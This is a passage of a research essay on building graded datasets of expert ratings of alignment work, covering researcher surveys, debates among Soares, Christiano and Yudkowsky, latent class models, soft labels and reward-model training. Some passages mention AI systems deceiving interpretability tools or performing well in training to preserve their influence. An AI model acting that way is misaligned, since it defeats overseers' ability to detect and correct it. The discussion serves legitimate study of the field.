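A more recent survey comes from Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), an organisation that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to rate 15 statements from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). The polls received 1,444 votes, about 96 per statement. A panel of 14 researchers had privately responded to 14 of the statements beforehand.

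The two samples differed most on the statement that, at the margin, work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) matters more than work on existential risks. The community's average was −1.2 and the panel's was +1.2. However, the panel was hardly typical of the field. Howie Lempel, who commented on the results, counted about five of its 14 members as mainly working on animal welfare or digital sentience, and at least two more as focused on suffering. The community also largely agreed (84%) that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, while the panel's average on that statement was only +0.4.

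Community opinion varied most on whether AI safety researchers neglect non-human suffering, with a standard deviation of 3.1. Either an even spread of votes or two opposing camps could produce a figure that high, since votes spread evenly over all 11 points would have a standard deviation of 3.2 and two equal camps at −3 and +3 would have one of 3.0. CaML describes two opposing camps in the votes, but the comments suggest that they partly answered different questions. Those who agreed tended to compare the attention that non-human suffering gets with how much of it there is, while those who disagreed compared that attention with what most people think.

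Even a real split on one statement would not be enough to identify schools of thought. CaML's report gives results for each statement separately, so it does not show whether people who agree about animals also agree about interpretability.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for connections among experts' views on AI. He emailed nine statements to 1,090 AI experts and got 111 responses. Respondents who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off a misbehaving AI. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view and contrasts it with an "uncontrollable agent" view.

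These clusters group statements, though, not people. Field linked two statements if experts' answers to them correlated at 0.25 or more, and at that threshold one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The same correlations would also appear if experts were spread evenly from relaxed to worried.

The survey provides little information about alignment researchers in particular. Only 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, and this group's published averages are all multiples of one seventh, so it probably had seven people. Their average agreement that we can always switch off a misbehaving AI was 1.29 out of 5, compared with 2.93 among academics. Sorting people by their answers to Field's statements would therefore put most alignment researchers in the same group, so a dataset builder needs questions on which people already worried about AI disagree.

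### Public arguments over the same work

Public exchanges show how a general assumption shapes judgements of particular work. In *On How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assessed about a dozen of his colleagues' plans. Nearly every verdict depends on whether he thinks the plan deals with a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly generalise far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not.

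One of the plans, eliciting latent knowledge, is to train a second system to report what the main AI knows, including whether it is considering deception, so that researchers can correct it early. Soares objects that the main AI may gain its most important abilities outside this training. Humans similarly accumulated most of their technical knowledge through culture rather than genes, and they invented birth control although evolution had selected them for reproduction. An AI that made a similar leap might form concepts that the second system could not read, just when the reports mattered most.

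Paul Christiano, who has worked on eliciting latent knowledge, rejects this picture of AI development in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin*. He expects developers to keep training AI systems as the systems gradually become more intelligent, so no method has to keep working through one drastic leap. He also thinks animal breeding is a better analogy for AI training than natural selection, because developers can choose what they select for. He argues that humans would quite likely be friendly if they had been carefully bred for friendliness. On this view, a tool that works on today's systems is a sensible starting point, since researchers can repair it as the systems change.

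Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether people could check alignment research written by a powerful AI. Yudkowsky thinks they could not. Christiano replies that in almost every field, verifying a result is much easier than producing it. The best support for Yudkowsky is probably the hard-to-supervise tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe, where the people checking the work make systematic errors. A rater's opinion on this question will affect their verdict on every plan to automate alignment research.

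*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* traces at least five of Christiano's objections to one forecast, that AI will advance gradually rather than in jumps. If so, a single belief can make two researchers seem to belong to opposed schools on many topics. The review, which is mostly critical of Christiano, also gives a reason for pessimism that doesn't depend on this forecast. Ignorance about AI should make people more worried, on this view, because AI is like a rocket: if its designers have overlooked something important, it is much more likely to explode than to become more efficient.

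*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects reviews of Carlsmith's report, which argues for such a risk in six steps. Reviewers gave a probability for each step, assuming the earlier ones held. The table compares Carlsmith's probabilities with those of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the most worried reviewers, and the philosopher David Thorstad, the least worried.

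| Step in the argument | Kokotajlo | Carlsmith | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, developers can build AI that plans and acts strategically | 77% | 65% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive ones that would seek power | 75% | 40% | 0.1% |
| Some systems seek power with serious consequences | 90% | 65% | 30% |
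| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 95% | 40% | 0.5% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 98% | 95% | 98% |
| Overall estimate | 65% | 5% | 0.00002% |

Kokotajlo and Thorstad nearly agree on when such AI will be possible and on how bad a permanent loss of control would be. Their answers differ by a factor of 750 on the difficulty of building safe versions and by a factor of 190 on whether humanity loses control. Their answers on every other step differ by a factor of five or less.

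Thorstad wanted a better argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would all have reason to acquire power. He still wants one in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026). The argument for catastrophe needs a strong version of this claim, that AIs would seek enough power to disempower humanity, and he finds that none of the leading defences establishes it. The other side can reply that training may not reveal the problem. Christiano, who is not a pessimist by the standards of this debate, thinks a sufficiently capable AI with almost any motivation would perform well in training, because that preserves its influence over the world.

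Soares also reviewed the report and put the overall risk above 77%. He objected to the six steps themselves, which shows that the form of a question can favour one side. In his view, multiplying the steps' probabilities makes catastrophe seem to require many things to go wrong, when survival requires many things to go right.

The reviewers do not fall into two obvious groups. Ten of the 12 overall estimates run from 0.4% to more than 77%, and none of these is more than four times the one below it. Similarly, *Disagreements about Alignment* treats the dispute over evidence from current systems as a spectrum. The essay suggests that most researchers fall somewhere between thinking that success on weaker systems settles the matter and thinking that it shows nothing about AGI. We cannot infer the views of the whole field from a dozen invited reviewers, but a dataset builder should take seriously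 the possibility that researchers' positions lie along a line rather than in separate schools.

### Asking raters where they stand

The easiest way to assign raters to schools of thought is to ask them where they belong. They could choose one, several or none from a list, and add a sentence about what they think each chosen label means. This method is not circular, because it does not use the ratings. But it works only if the list contains labels that people accept and understand in the same way.

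Using a short list of questions that divide researchers avoids labels altogether. The public exchanges suggest such questions, and raters could answer each with a probability.

| Dividing question | Works whose ratings the answer should affect |
|---|---|
| Will a typical safety result on today's models also hold for far more capable ones? | Experiments on current models |
| Will AI abilities make a sudden jump rather than grow steadily? | Plans that rely on testing and repairing each generation |
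| Will advanced AI seek power unless developers find a way to prevent it? | Threat models and overall safety strategies |
| Could experts find a serious flaw in research written by an AI more capable than they are? | Plans to automate alignment research |

Researchers can find further questions by analysing what people have already said. Field started from 42 interviews with AI experts, used a language model to extract the main objections to AI safety, and turned these into his nine statements. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, which they classed as current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or values. Speakers who reached opposing conclusions about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and causal claims. For example, the optimist Yann LeCun and the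 pessimist Roman Yampolskiy agree that extinction would be unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

The method is risky because 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the models had to infer, and podcast guests are not a sample of alignment researchers. But the result fits the written exchanges, and it suggests that questions about the future will divide raters better than questions about current evidence or moral values.

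The questions need precise wording. A reader told CaML that his answers could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on the definitions, so "far more capable" in the table would need a definition. The builder should also drop any question whose answers do not help predict ratings of papers that were not used to choose it, because a question can divide the field sharply and still have no effect on how people judge research.

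### Grouping raters by their ratings

Raters can also be grouped without any questions, from their ratings alone. A latent class model assumes that each rater belongs to one of K groups that nobody observes. In the model of Dawid and Skene it was the work that had a hidden label, whereas here it is the rater. In the simplest version, a rating y_ij is 1 if rater j approves work i and 0 otherwise. Group k makes up a share π_k of the raters, and its members approve work i with probability p_ki. The probability of all of rater j's ratings is then

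P(ratings of j) = Σ_k π_k Π_i p_ki^(y_ij) · (1 − p_ki)^(1 − y_ij)

A program fits the model as follows:

1. It starts with random guesses for the shares and the approval probabilities.
2. For each rater, it calculates the probability of belonging to each group, given the ratings so far.
3. It re-estimates each group's approval probabilities from everyone's ratings, counting each rater in proportion to their probability of membership, and updates the shares.
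4. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle, then starts again from other guesses, because a bad start can lead to a poor solution.

Suppose there are two equally large groups of raters. Group A approves experimental papers with probability 0.8 and theoretical ones with probability 0.3, and group B has these probabilities swapped. A rater approves two experimental papers and rejects a theoretical one. A member of A would do this with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.448, and a member of B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.018. The rater therefore belongs to A with probability 0.448 / (0.448 + 0.018), or 96%.

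When raters give scores from 0 to 9, each group needs a distribution over scores instead of a single approval probability. The model should also account for each rater's general strictness. Otherwise it may only separate harsh raters from lenient ones.

Cultural consensus theory, which comes from anthropology, adds a way to separate a careless member of one group from a member of another. It was designed for questions whose correct answers the researcher does not know, such as which illnesses a community regards as contagious. The original version assumes that everybody draws on one shared answer key. In 2012 Royce Anders and William Batchelder extended it to several keys, or "consensus truths". Leaving out their allowance for harder and easier questions, a rater j in group k answers "yes" to question i with probability

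P(y_ij = 1) = d_j · z_ki + (1 − d_j) · g_j

Here z_ki is the group's answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The rater knows that answer with probability d_j, and otherwise guesses "yes" with probability g_j. The program estimates the keys, the group memberships, d_j and g_j together. If d_j is low, the rater's answers are unreliable evidence of their own group's view. A rater with a low g_j tends to say no when guessing.

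With d = 0.7 and g = 0.5, a rater gives the group's answer 85% of the time. Two members of the same group agree 74.5% of the time, and members of groups with opposite answers agree 25.5% of the time. We can use these rates to check roughly whether schools could explain the 53% agreement that Baig and colleagues found. If their ten raters had formed two such groups of five, the groups would have needed opposite preferences on nearly four fifths of the pairs of proposals. That seems implausible for schools within one field, so much of the disagreement was probably individual.

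The word "truth" is misleading when applied to research, because a group's key contains whatever its members tend to say, and a high d_j means only that a rater is typical of the group. The model also assumes that each group has one answer for every work. Researchers who share all their main assumptions may still split evenly on a paper, and in that case a latent class model describes them better.

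### Letting hidden ratings decide the number of groups

With enough groups, either model can fit almost any set of ratings, since in the extreme case every rater has their own group. The builder should therefore judge the models on ratings that were not used to fit them. One way is to split the ratings at random into ten equal parts. For each part, the builder fits models with one, two, three or more groups to the other nine parts, then adds up the log probabilities each model assigns to the ratings left out. Summing these results over all ten parts gives a total score for each number of groups. The builder should choose the number with the highest score, though a smaller number is safer if the scores are nearly equal.

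The builder has to scatter the hidden ratings across raters and papers. If all of one rater's ratings are hidden, the model cannot place that person in a group, and if all of one paper's ratings are hidden, it cannot estimate what any group thinks of that paper.

We can test the two-group model by hiding the rating that the rater who probably belongs to group A gave a third experimental paper. The model predicts approval with probability 0.78, while a single-group model uses the overall average, 0.55. If the rater approved the paper, the two-group model gets a better log score (−0.25 against −0.60), but if the rater rejected it, the two-group model does much worse (−1.52 against −0.80). Its average score is higher only if raters like this one approve experimental papers more than about two thirds of the time, so a model whose groups appear in the visible ratings only by chance will usually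 score worse than the single-group model.

A model with three groups can beat a model with one in this comparison even if there are no separate schools. If researchers are spread along a line from trusting current evidence to dismissing it, the three-group model can do better by cutting that line into three pieces. The builder should therefore test a model that gives every rater a position on a continuous scale. If that model predicts the hidden ratings as well or better, it is more honest to report how verdicts change along the scale than to name schools. If the group model predicts better, the builder should check whether the groups also differ on the dividing questions. Groups that differ on none of them may reflect something else, such as research topic or seniority.

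### Whether reviewers favour their own school

Most of the measured evidence on schools of thought comes from peer review in other fields. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) examines 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. The journal tells reviewers to judge only a study's scientific validity, not its importance. Agreement between reviewers was still poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19 in the first round.

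Teplitskiy and colleagues measured how closely each reviewer was connected to a manuscript's authors through joint publications. They then compared the scores that reviewers gave the same manuscript, on a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept). Compared with an author's own co-authors, reviewers who had published with an author's co-author but not with an author scored the manuscript 0.14 points lower, and more distant reviewers scored it 0.23 points lower. The estimated chance that a reviewer recommended rejection rose from 7% for the closest reviewers to 20% for the most distant.

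Reviewers who were co-authors of an author's co-author scored manuscripts about 0.09 points higher than more distant reviewers did. Friendship might explain favour from direct co-authors, but these reviewers had little to gain from a kind review. Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that people who are close in the co-authorship network tend to share views on contested scientific questions, and that this is the main reason for the favour they show. They also cite Travis and Collins's study of physics grants, in which committee members considered which camp a referee belonged to. One member asked for more reports because all the referees came from a "mutual admiration society".

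The explanation is plausible, but the data do not show it directly, because nobody asked the reviewers what they believed. Reviewers knew who the authors were, and the authors had nominated more than half of the closest reviewers. Reviewers closer in the network may also understand a method better or know its authors socially.

The effect is also small. The gap of 0.09 points is about a tenth of the standard deviation of first-round scores, and closeness alone explained only 0.4% of the variation between reviewers of the same manuscript. Co-authorship is a crude proxy for a school, so the true effect of shared assumptions may well be larger, especially in alignment, where some researchers doubt that a whole class of experiments is relevant. But the study gives no reason to expect that schools will explain most disagreements, and a dataset builder should not assign raters based on who their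 co-authors are. It is still worth recording whether a rater has published with a paper's authors, so that agreement due to friendship is not mistaken for agreement due to shared assumptions.

### How assignments go wrong

People often reject the labels that others give them. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* calls the two camps "Prosers", who favour experiments and gradual improvement, and "Poets", who favour theory and solving problems on paper in advance. Yudkowsky objected to being called a Poet. He does not believe that solutions on paper will work either, and wants humanity to stop and enhance human intelligence before going on. Soares warns that the colleagues in his imaginary dialogues are not the real people, and that he has probably misunderstood some of their proposals. A builder should therefore never assign a rater to a school based on an opponent's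 description.

Some people fit two schools or none. The reviewer who proposed "Prosers" and "Poets" identifies as a Poet, but has longer AI timelines than Christiano or Yudkowsky, is more optimistic than Yudkowsky, and disagrees with both about which route to alignment is most promising. Forcing such a rater into one group makes that group's verdict less accurate. A latent class model can instead assign someone a 60% probability of belonging to one group and 40% to another. These probabilities represent uncertainty about which group the person belongs to. Representing someone who firmly holds a mixture of views may require a model that allows partial membership.

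Many schools will also have too few raters to estimate their verdicts reliably. If half of a school's members would approve a paper, an estimate from five raters has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and it takes 25 raters to reduce this to 10. With only one rater, as with each of the psychiatrists' outlooks, nobody can tell whether the ratings reflect a school or one person's habits. The builder can merge small schools that answer the dividing questions alike, or keep their ratings without claiming to know each school's verdict.

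Views also change. Christiano writes that in 2019 he gave humanity about even odds of rising to a challenge like AI, and that the response to COVID made him less confident. In 2024, most of AE Studio's respondents did not expect AGI within five years, but such forecasts can change quickly when AI improves. Thorstad, however, was making much the same objection in 2026 as in his review of Carlsmith's report. Raters should answer the dividing questions again in every round, and each rating should include the answers its rater gave at the time.

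Even when researchers are assigned to the right schools, a school's average can be a poor guide to what an individual member thinks. Suppose one school gives a paper an average score of 6 and another gives it 4, with a standard deviation of 2 within each school. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the less favourable school will still score the paper higher than a random member of the other in about 24% of cases. A grader that knew only researchers' schools would probably also have mispredicted two views from the public exchanges. Soares, one of the most pessimistic participants, strongly supports more work on interpretability, although he doubts that it will solve the hardest problems. Christiano, a leading advocate of learning from experiments, agrees with Yudkowsky that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties.

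## Turning a handful of ratings into a training target

Once the raters have schools, the builder has to turn each work's few scores into the distribution that the grader will learn to predict. The simplest candidate is the empirical soft label:

p̂(y|x) = n_y / n

Here x is the work, y is a possible verdict, and n_y of the n raters gave that verdict. One school rated the invented deception paper 8, 7, 8 and the other rated it 3, 2, 3. Every score other than 2, 3, 7 and 8 therefore gets zero probability, which implies that no expert could ever give the paper a 6.

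The builder would rather know how all the relevant experts would split. If they belong to schools, that distribution is a mixture:

p(y|x) = Σ_s w_s · p(y|x, s)

The sum runs over the schools s. p(y|x, s) is the share of school s that would give work x the verdict y. The weight w_s is the share that school s gets when verdicts are combined, and the weights add up to 1. The left-hand side, p(y|x), is the anonymous spread, which is this mixture without the schools' names.

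Removing the names can't be undone. With the two schools weighted equally, the deception paper's share of 8s is 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1/3, since no sceptic gave it an 8. One rater in each school gave the confusing paper an 8, so its share is 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/3 as well.

Counting raters also weights each school by how many of its members happened to rate the paper. If four sceptics and two members of the other school had rated the deception paper, two thirds of the soft label would fall on low scores, even though nobody had changed their opinion. It is safer to build one target per school and choose the weights when the verdicts are combined.

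### What six raters can show

If a share p of all experts favours a paper, the share among n randomly chosen raters has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). When the experts are evenly divided, this is 0.20 for six raters and 0.07 for fifty. Six raters from an evenly divided field will split 6–0 or 5–1 about 22% of the time, which makes the paper look much less contested than it is. A paper can also look more contested than it is. If 80% of experts favour it, there is still a 10% chance that at most three of the six raters will.

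Recruiting a fixed number of raters from each school reduces the error, because chance no longer decides how many raters come from each. Suppose two equally weighted schools favour a paper at rates of 90% and 10%. With three raters from each, the combined share has a standard error of 0.12, compared with 0.20 for six raters drawn without regard to school. Each school's own share is less certain, with a standard error of 0.17, or 0.29 if the school is evenly divided.

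Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured how much such errors harm a trained model. The data were 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people chose one of three labels for how the sentences are logically related. Kohli trained models on soft labels made from random subsets of these people's answers and compared them with models trained on majority labels and models trained on all 100 answers. The table shows the share of the possible improvement achieved with each number of raters.

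| Raters per item | Matching the spread of answers | Telling which items are contested |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

The first measure depends mostly on the most common answer, which a few raters can estimate, while the second also depends on the rarer answers. A grader of contested research needs to do well on the second measure more than the first, so three raters per paper would be a poor basis for training it. The figures may also overstate how well small panels work, because Kohli always used all 100 answers to decide when to stop training, and a scale from 0 to 9 has more answers whose shares must be estimated than a choice of three labels. For polarization between groups of raters, *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that about 20 raters per item give a reasonably reliable estimate and that further raters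 add little.

### Steadying the estimate

Few works will ever get 20 expert ratings. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls an unreliable estimate towards something better known. For soft labels, statisticians use a Dirichlet prior, a statement of how plausible each possible split of opinion was before anyone rated the work. In practice this means adding imaginary raters:

target(y) = (n_y + α · m_y) / (n + α)

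Here m_y is the share of verdict y across all works, and α is the number of imaginary raters, who vote in those proportions. Suppose all six raters favour a paper, the average paper has 50% support, and α is 4. The target is then (6 + 2)/10, or 80%, instead of 100%.

Shrinkage makes the estimate steadier but biases it towards the average. With these settings, the typical error for an evenly divided paper falls from 0.20 to 0.12. For a paper that 90% of experts favour, it rises from 0.12 to 0.18, because the imaginary raters pull the estimate down by 0.16 on average. Shrinkage reduces the typical error only if the true share of experts in favour is between about 18% and 82%. When applied to the full rating scale, it also blurs splits between raters. If 20% of all scores in the dataset are 5s, the deception paper's target assigns 8% to a score of 5, which none of its raters gave. Shrinking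 each school towards its own average does less damage.

The right α depends on how much works differ in the ratings they receive. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) fitted Dirichlet distributions to several datasets. For the toxicity of social media comments, the fitted prior is equivalent to 2.7 imaginary raters, so six real ratings would count for more than twice as much as the prior. For one question about job-related tweets, it is equivalent to about 1,470, so six ratings would hardly matter. Nobody has published a figure for alignment papers, but a builder can try several values and keep the one that best predicts hidden ratings.

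A builder should shrink less when the targets are for training than when they are the final answer about one paper. Sampling errors go in both directions, so they partly cancel when a model learns from many similar works. Shrinkage always biases targets towards the average, and the model will learn that bias. Light shrinkage can still be useful. When Kohli added the equivalent of one imaginary rater to ten real ones, the model matched the spread of answers almost as well as with 100 raters. It did not get significantly better at identifying which items were contested, as expected, because the same imaginary rater joins every panel.

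A rater's other ratings are a second source of information. If a rater's first two scores average two points below everyone else's, the gap may be due to strictness or chance. Suppose strictness varies between raters with a standard deviation of 1, and single scores vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 2. The best estimate of the rater's strictness after k papers is then k/(k + 4) of the observed gap. For a two-point gap, that is 0.7 points after two papers and 1.7 after twenty. Statisticians call this partial pooling, because it treats raters as related but not identical. Xu and Jurgens conclude from their survey that the most successful models of disagreement use some form of it.

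Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, went further and predicted whole ratings. They showed a language model ten of a rater's earlier ratings, asked how that person would rate a new item, and combined the predictions into a soft label. One of their datasets had only four expert raters, who scored paraphrases from −5 to +5. The predicted distributions were on average about 1.2 points away from the real ones, compared with 3.2 for a baseline that always gave the most frequent answer. The predictions also reproduced one expert's tendency to give zeros.

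However, the models often predicted unanimity on items that looked straightforward but had divided the raters. Predicted ratings of alignment papers could go wrong in the same way and would also miss when an experiment impresses a sceptic. A builder who uses them to fill gaps should mark them as predictions and never count them as evidence that a school exists.

### One expert's doubt and several experts' disagreement

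A wide distribution can mean that the experts disagree or that each of them is unsure. Suppose that six experts can give probabilities for a paper's score instead of a single number. Three panels show what can happen:

| Panel | Average of the six distributions | Variance within experts | Variance between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all say "probably 5, perhaps 2 or 8" | 60% at 5, 20% each at 2 and 8 | 3.6 | 0 |
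| B: three are sure of 8, three are sure of 2 | 50% each at 2 and 8 | 0 | 9 |
| C: all give 2 and 8 even odds | 50% each at 2 and 8 | 9 | 0 |

The two variances add up to the variance of the average distribution. Panels B and C have the same average distribution but call for different responses. In panel B, each side thinks it already has the answer, while the experts in panel C agree about what they don't know and would probably welcome the same follow-up experiment.

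Asking raters for a single score makes this problem worse. Everyone in panel A would say 5, and the soft label would show complete agreement about a paper that all six find hard to judge. The experts in panel C might pick 2 or 8 more or less at random, and their scores would look just like panel B's. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish these effects of forced choice from raters' slips and real differences between raters. They suggest letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. In their test on toxic comments, the usual validation methods, which rely on forced choices, selected an AI judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. Their model assumes that all raters choose among reasonable answers in the same way, which is doubtful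 for experts from different schools of thought.

Liberty Street Economics (2015), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes economic surveys in which professional forecasters give a forecast and the probability that the result will fall in each of several ranges. The width of each forecaster's distribution measures that person's uncertainty, and the distance between forecasts measures disagreement.

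Machine learning researchers have collected similar data, but they often average it, which makes panels B and C identical again. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), three to ten annotators per image each give a distribution over labels, and the soft label is the mean of these distributions.

*Subjective Logic Encodings* (Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou, 2025) keeps more of the information by dividing each rater's opinion into belief in particular labels and an uncommitted remainder, which it enlarges if the rater is unreliable. Suppose one rater puts 0.5 on "good", another puts 0.5 on "weak", and both leave the rest uncommitted. Their combined opinion is one third "good", one third "weak" and one third uncommitted. Adding more such pairs shrinks the uncommitted part towards zero and keeps the two sides equal, so the target distinguishes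 a split backed by many ratings from one backed by few.

The combined opinion still doesn't show who was unsure, because several hesitant raters can produce the same result as one confident rater. The method also counts every rater as separate evidence, although raters from the same school of thought may all rely on one assumption. Vasilakes and colleagues tested it on artificial data because they knew of no real dataset that records confidence, reliability and disagreement together.

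### What to record

A dataset of alignment ratings could record all three at little extra cost. Besides the written reason and some repeat ratings, the organisers should ask each rater for:

- the single score that the rater would give if forced to choose
- the probability that the work deserves a score of 0–2, 3–4, 5–6 or 7–9
- what would move the score to another band, such as a better understanding of the proof or the result of a particular experiment
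- a score that assumes the results carry over to more capable systems, a score that assumes they don't, and the probability that they do.

The last item may explain the difference between panels B and C. All 12 experts might give the paper an 8 if its results carry over and a 2 if they don't. In panel C everyone thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, while in panel B three people are sure the results carry over and three are sure they don't. The experts would then disagree only about the assumption that the results carry over.

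If the grader should predict experts' verdicts, its main target should come from the single scores. The probabilities can be a second target, so the grader can report that experts would probably give a 5, but with little confidence.

### More works or more raters

A fixed budget can buy many works with few ratings each or few works with many. The best division depends on the purpose.

In *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) compared ways to divide a fixed number of training labels among sentence pairs like those Kohli used later. They measured the mismatch between the predicted and real spreads of labels by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. With 1,000 labels, 500 pairs with two labels each did slightly better than 1,000 pairs with one (a divergence of 0.453 against 0.467).

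In one experiment with 150,000 labels, 5,000 single labels were replaced with ten labels for each of 500 items, and the model was trained on those items last. The mismatch fell from 0.572 to 0.216. Some of this improvement may have occurred because the items with ten labels came from the same collection as the test items, while those with single labels did not.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) favours spreading the budget of votes across items. It measures how much each revealed vote helps predict the rest of a panel's votes in three collections of emotional dialogue. The first vote reduced the prediction error by 0.583, 0.578 and 0.180, and the second by only 0.221, 0.184 and 0.069. Spreading a fixed number of votes evenly over the items beat concentrating them in all 15 budget settings, and the difference was significant in 14.

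Pandita and colleagues simulated two models, one that answers as people do and one whose answers are partly noise. They looked for the smallest number of ratings needed in a test to tell the models apart reliably.

| Dataset | Scoring against the majority label | Scoring against the whole spread |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
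| Offensive texts | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that testing the whole spread of ratings often takes more than ten. But with 1,000 ratings in total, using 120 raters per item leaves only about eight items, and eight papers could hardly represent alignment research. In the same simulation, the confidence interval for the difference between the models was narrowest with five to seven raters per item.

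The simulation also draws every rating independently, so it doesn't model strict raters or schools of thought. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) models the habits of individual raters, which raises the best number of ratings per item from 40 to 100 on the chatbot data and from 9 to 20 on toxic comments. If the aim is only to rank systems, rating more items is often better than collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating n documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice.

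An uneven division of ratings suits alignment research best. Most works would get a few ratings from each school, so that the grader can learn from a variety of works. A small core would get many, so that the builder can check how far to trust targets based on only a few. The builder should choose the core at random, because a core of famously divisive papers would make the field look more divided than it is, and Zhang and colleagues found only small differences between ways of choosing which items get several labels.

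### What a modest dataset would cost

The LMCA raters needed about 5 to 15 minutes for each short text. Suppose 20 researchers, ten from each of two schools, rate 175 texts of that length. The extra questions might take three minutes per rating, and discussion might take about nine minutes per text, as it did in the LMCA meetings.

| Task | Ratings | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| 150 texts, three raters from each school | 900 | 75–225 |
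| 25 core texts, all 20 raters | 500 | 42–125 |
| Repeat ratings for a tenth of these | 140 | 12–35 |
| Probabilities, conditional scores and reasons | (all 1,540) | 77 |
| Discussion of 50 texts by six raters each | – | 45 |
| Total | 1,540 | about 250–510 |

That is 13 to 25 hours per researcher, or $25,000 to $51,000 in total at an assumed $100 an hour. The first version of LMCA contained 1,458 ratings, so this number of ratings is realistic, although one person provided most of LMCA's and here the work has to be shared among people who disagree.

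This budget would give estimates of limited precision. In an evenly divided school, the share in favour would have a standard error of 0.16 for a core text and 0.29 for the others. Using full papers would also cost far more. If reading and rating one takes two hours, the 1,540 ratings alone would take 3,080 hours, or nearly four working weeks for each of the 20 researchers. A first dataset should therefore use short arguments, or summaries of papers the raters already know.

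## Training a grader on the spread of ratings

The grader has to learn to predict the target distribution for each work in the dataset from the text alone. Its output is a spread of ratings that doesn't identify individual raters. Most reward models learn only a single score for each answer. Developers train them by showing raters two answers and asking which is better. How this training handles disagreement among raters matters to anyone who wants to reuse such a model or collect comparisons of alignment papers.

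### How comparisons become a single score

The score usually comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula published in 1952. If item a has score u(a) and item b has score u(b), the probability that a rater prefers a is

P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers a to b is 50% when their scores are equal and 73% when a leads by one point. Whenever a rater prefers a, training reduces −log P(a over b), which raises a's score and lowers b's. Under this formula all disagreement is noise, meaning that raters sometimes pick the worse item, and do so more often when the two are close in quality.

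Raters from different schools of thought can also disagree because they accept different assumptions. In an invented example, 60% of raters give paper P a 6 and paper Q a 5. The other 40% reject an assumption that P depends on, and they give P a 0 and Q a 9.

| Paper | 60% of raters | 40% of raters | Average score | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 0 | 3.6 | 0.55 |
| Q | 5 | 9 | 6.6 | 0.45 |

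P wins 60% of the comparisons, so training scores it higher than Q by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, although Q has a much higher average. The last column shows the Borda count, a measure from voting theory. It is the average probability that an item beats each item in the pool, with the item's probability of beating itself set to one half, so P gets (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks items by their Borda counts. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each item any score.

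With more than two papers, the ranking can go against the majority as well as the average. This example is adapted slightly from one of the proofs to fit the scale from 0 to 9. A bold paper gets a 9 from 60% of raters and a 0 from the rest. A solid paper gets a 3 from 90% and a 1 from the others, and everyone gives a weak paper a 2. The bold paper has the highest average and beats each other paper 60% of the time. But the solid paper beats the weak one 90% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.60, against 0.57 for the bold paper. The rank of a divisive paper therefore depends on what else is in the pool, and adding more weak papers would push it further down. Copeland's rule, which ranks items by how many others they beat by a majority, would put the bold paper first, and a developer can apply it to the same comparisons.

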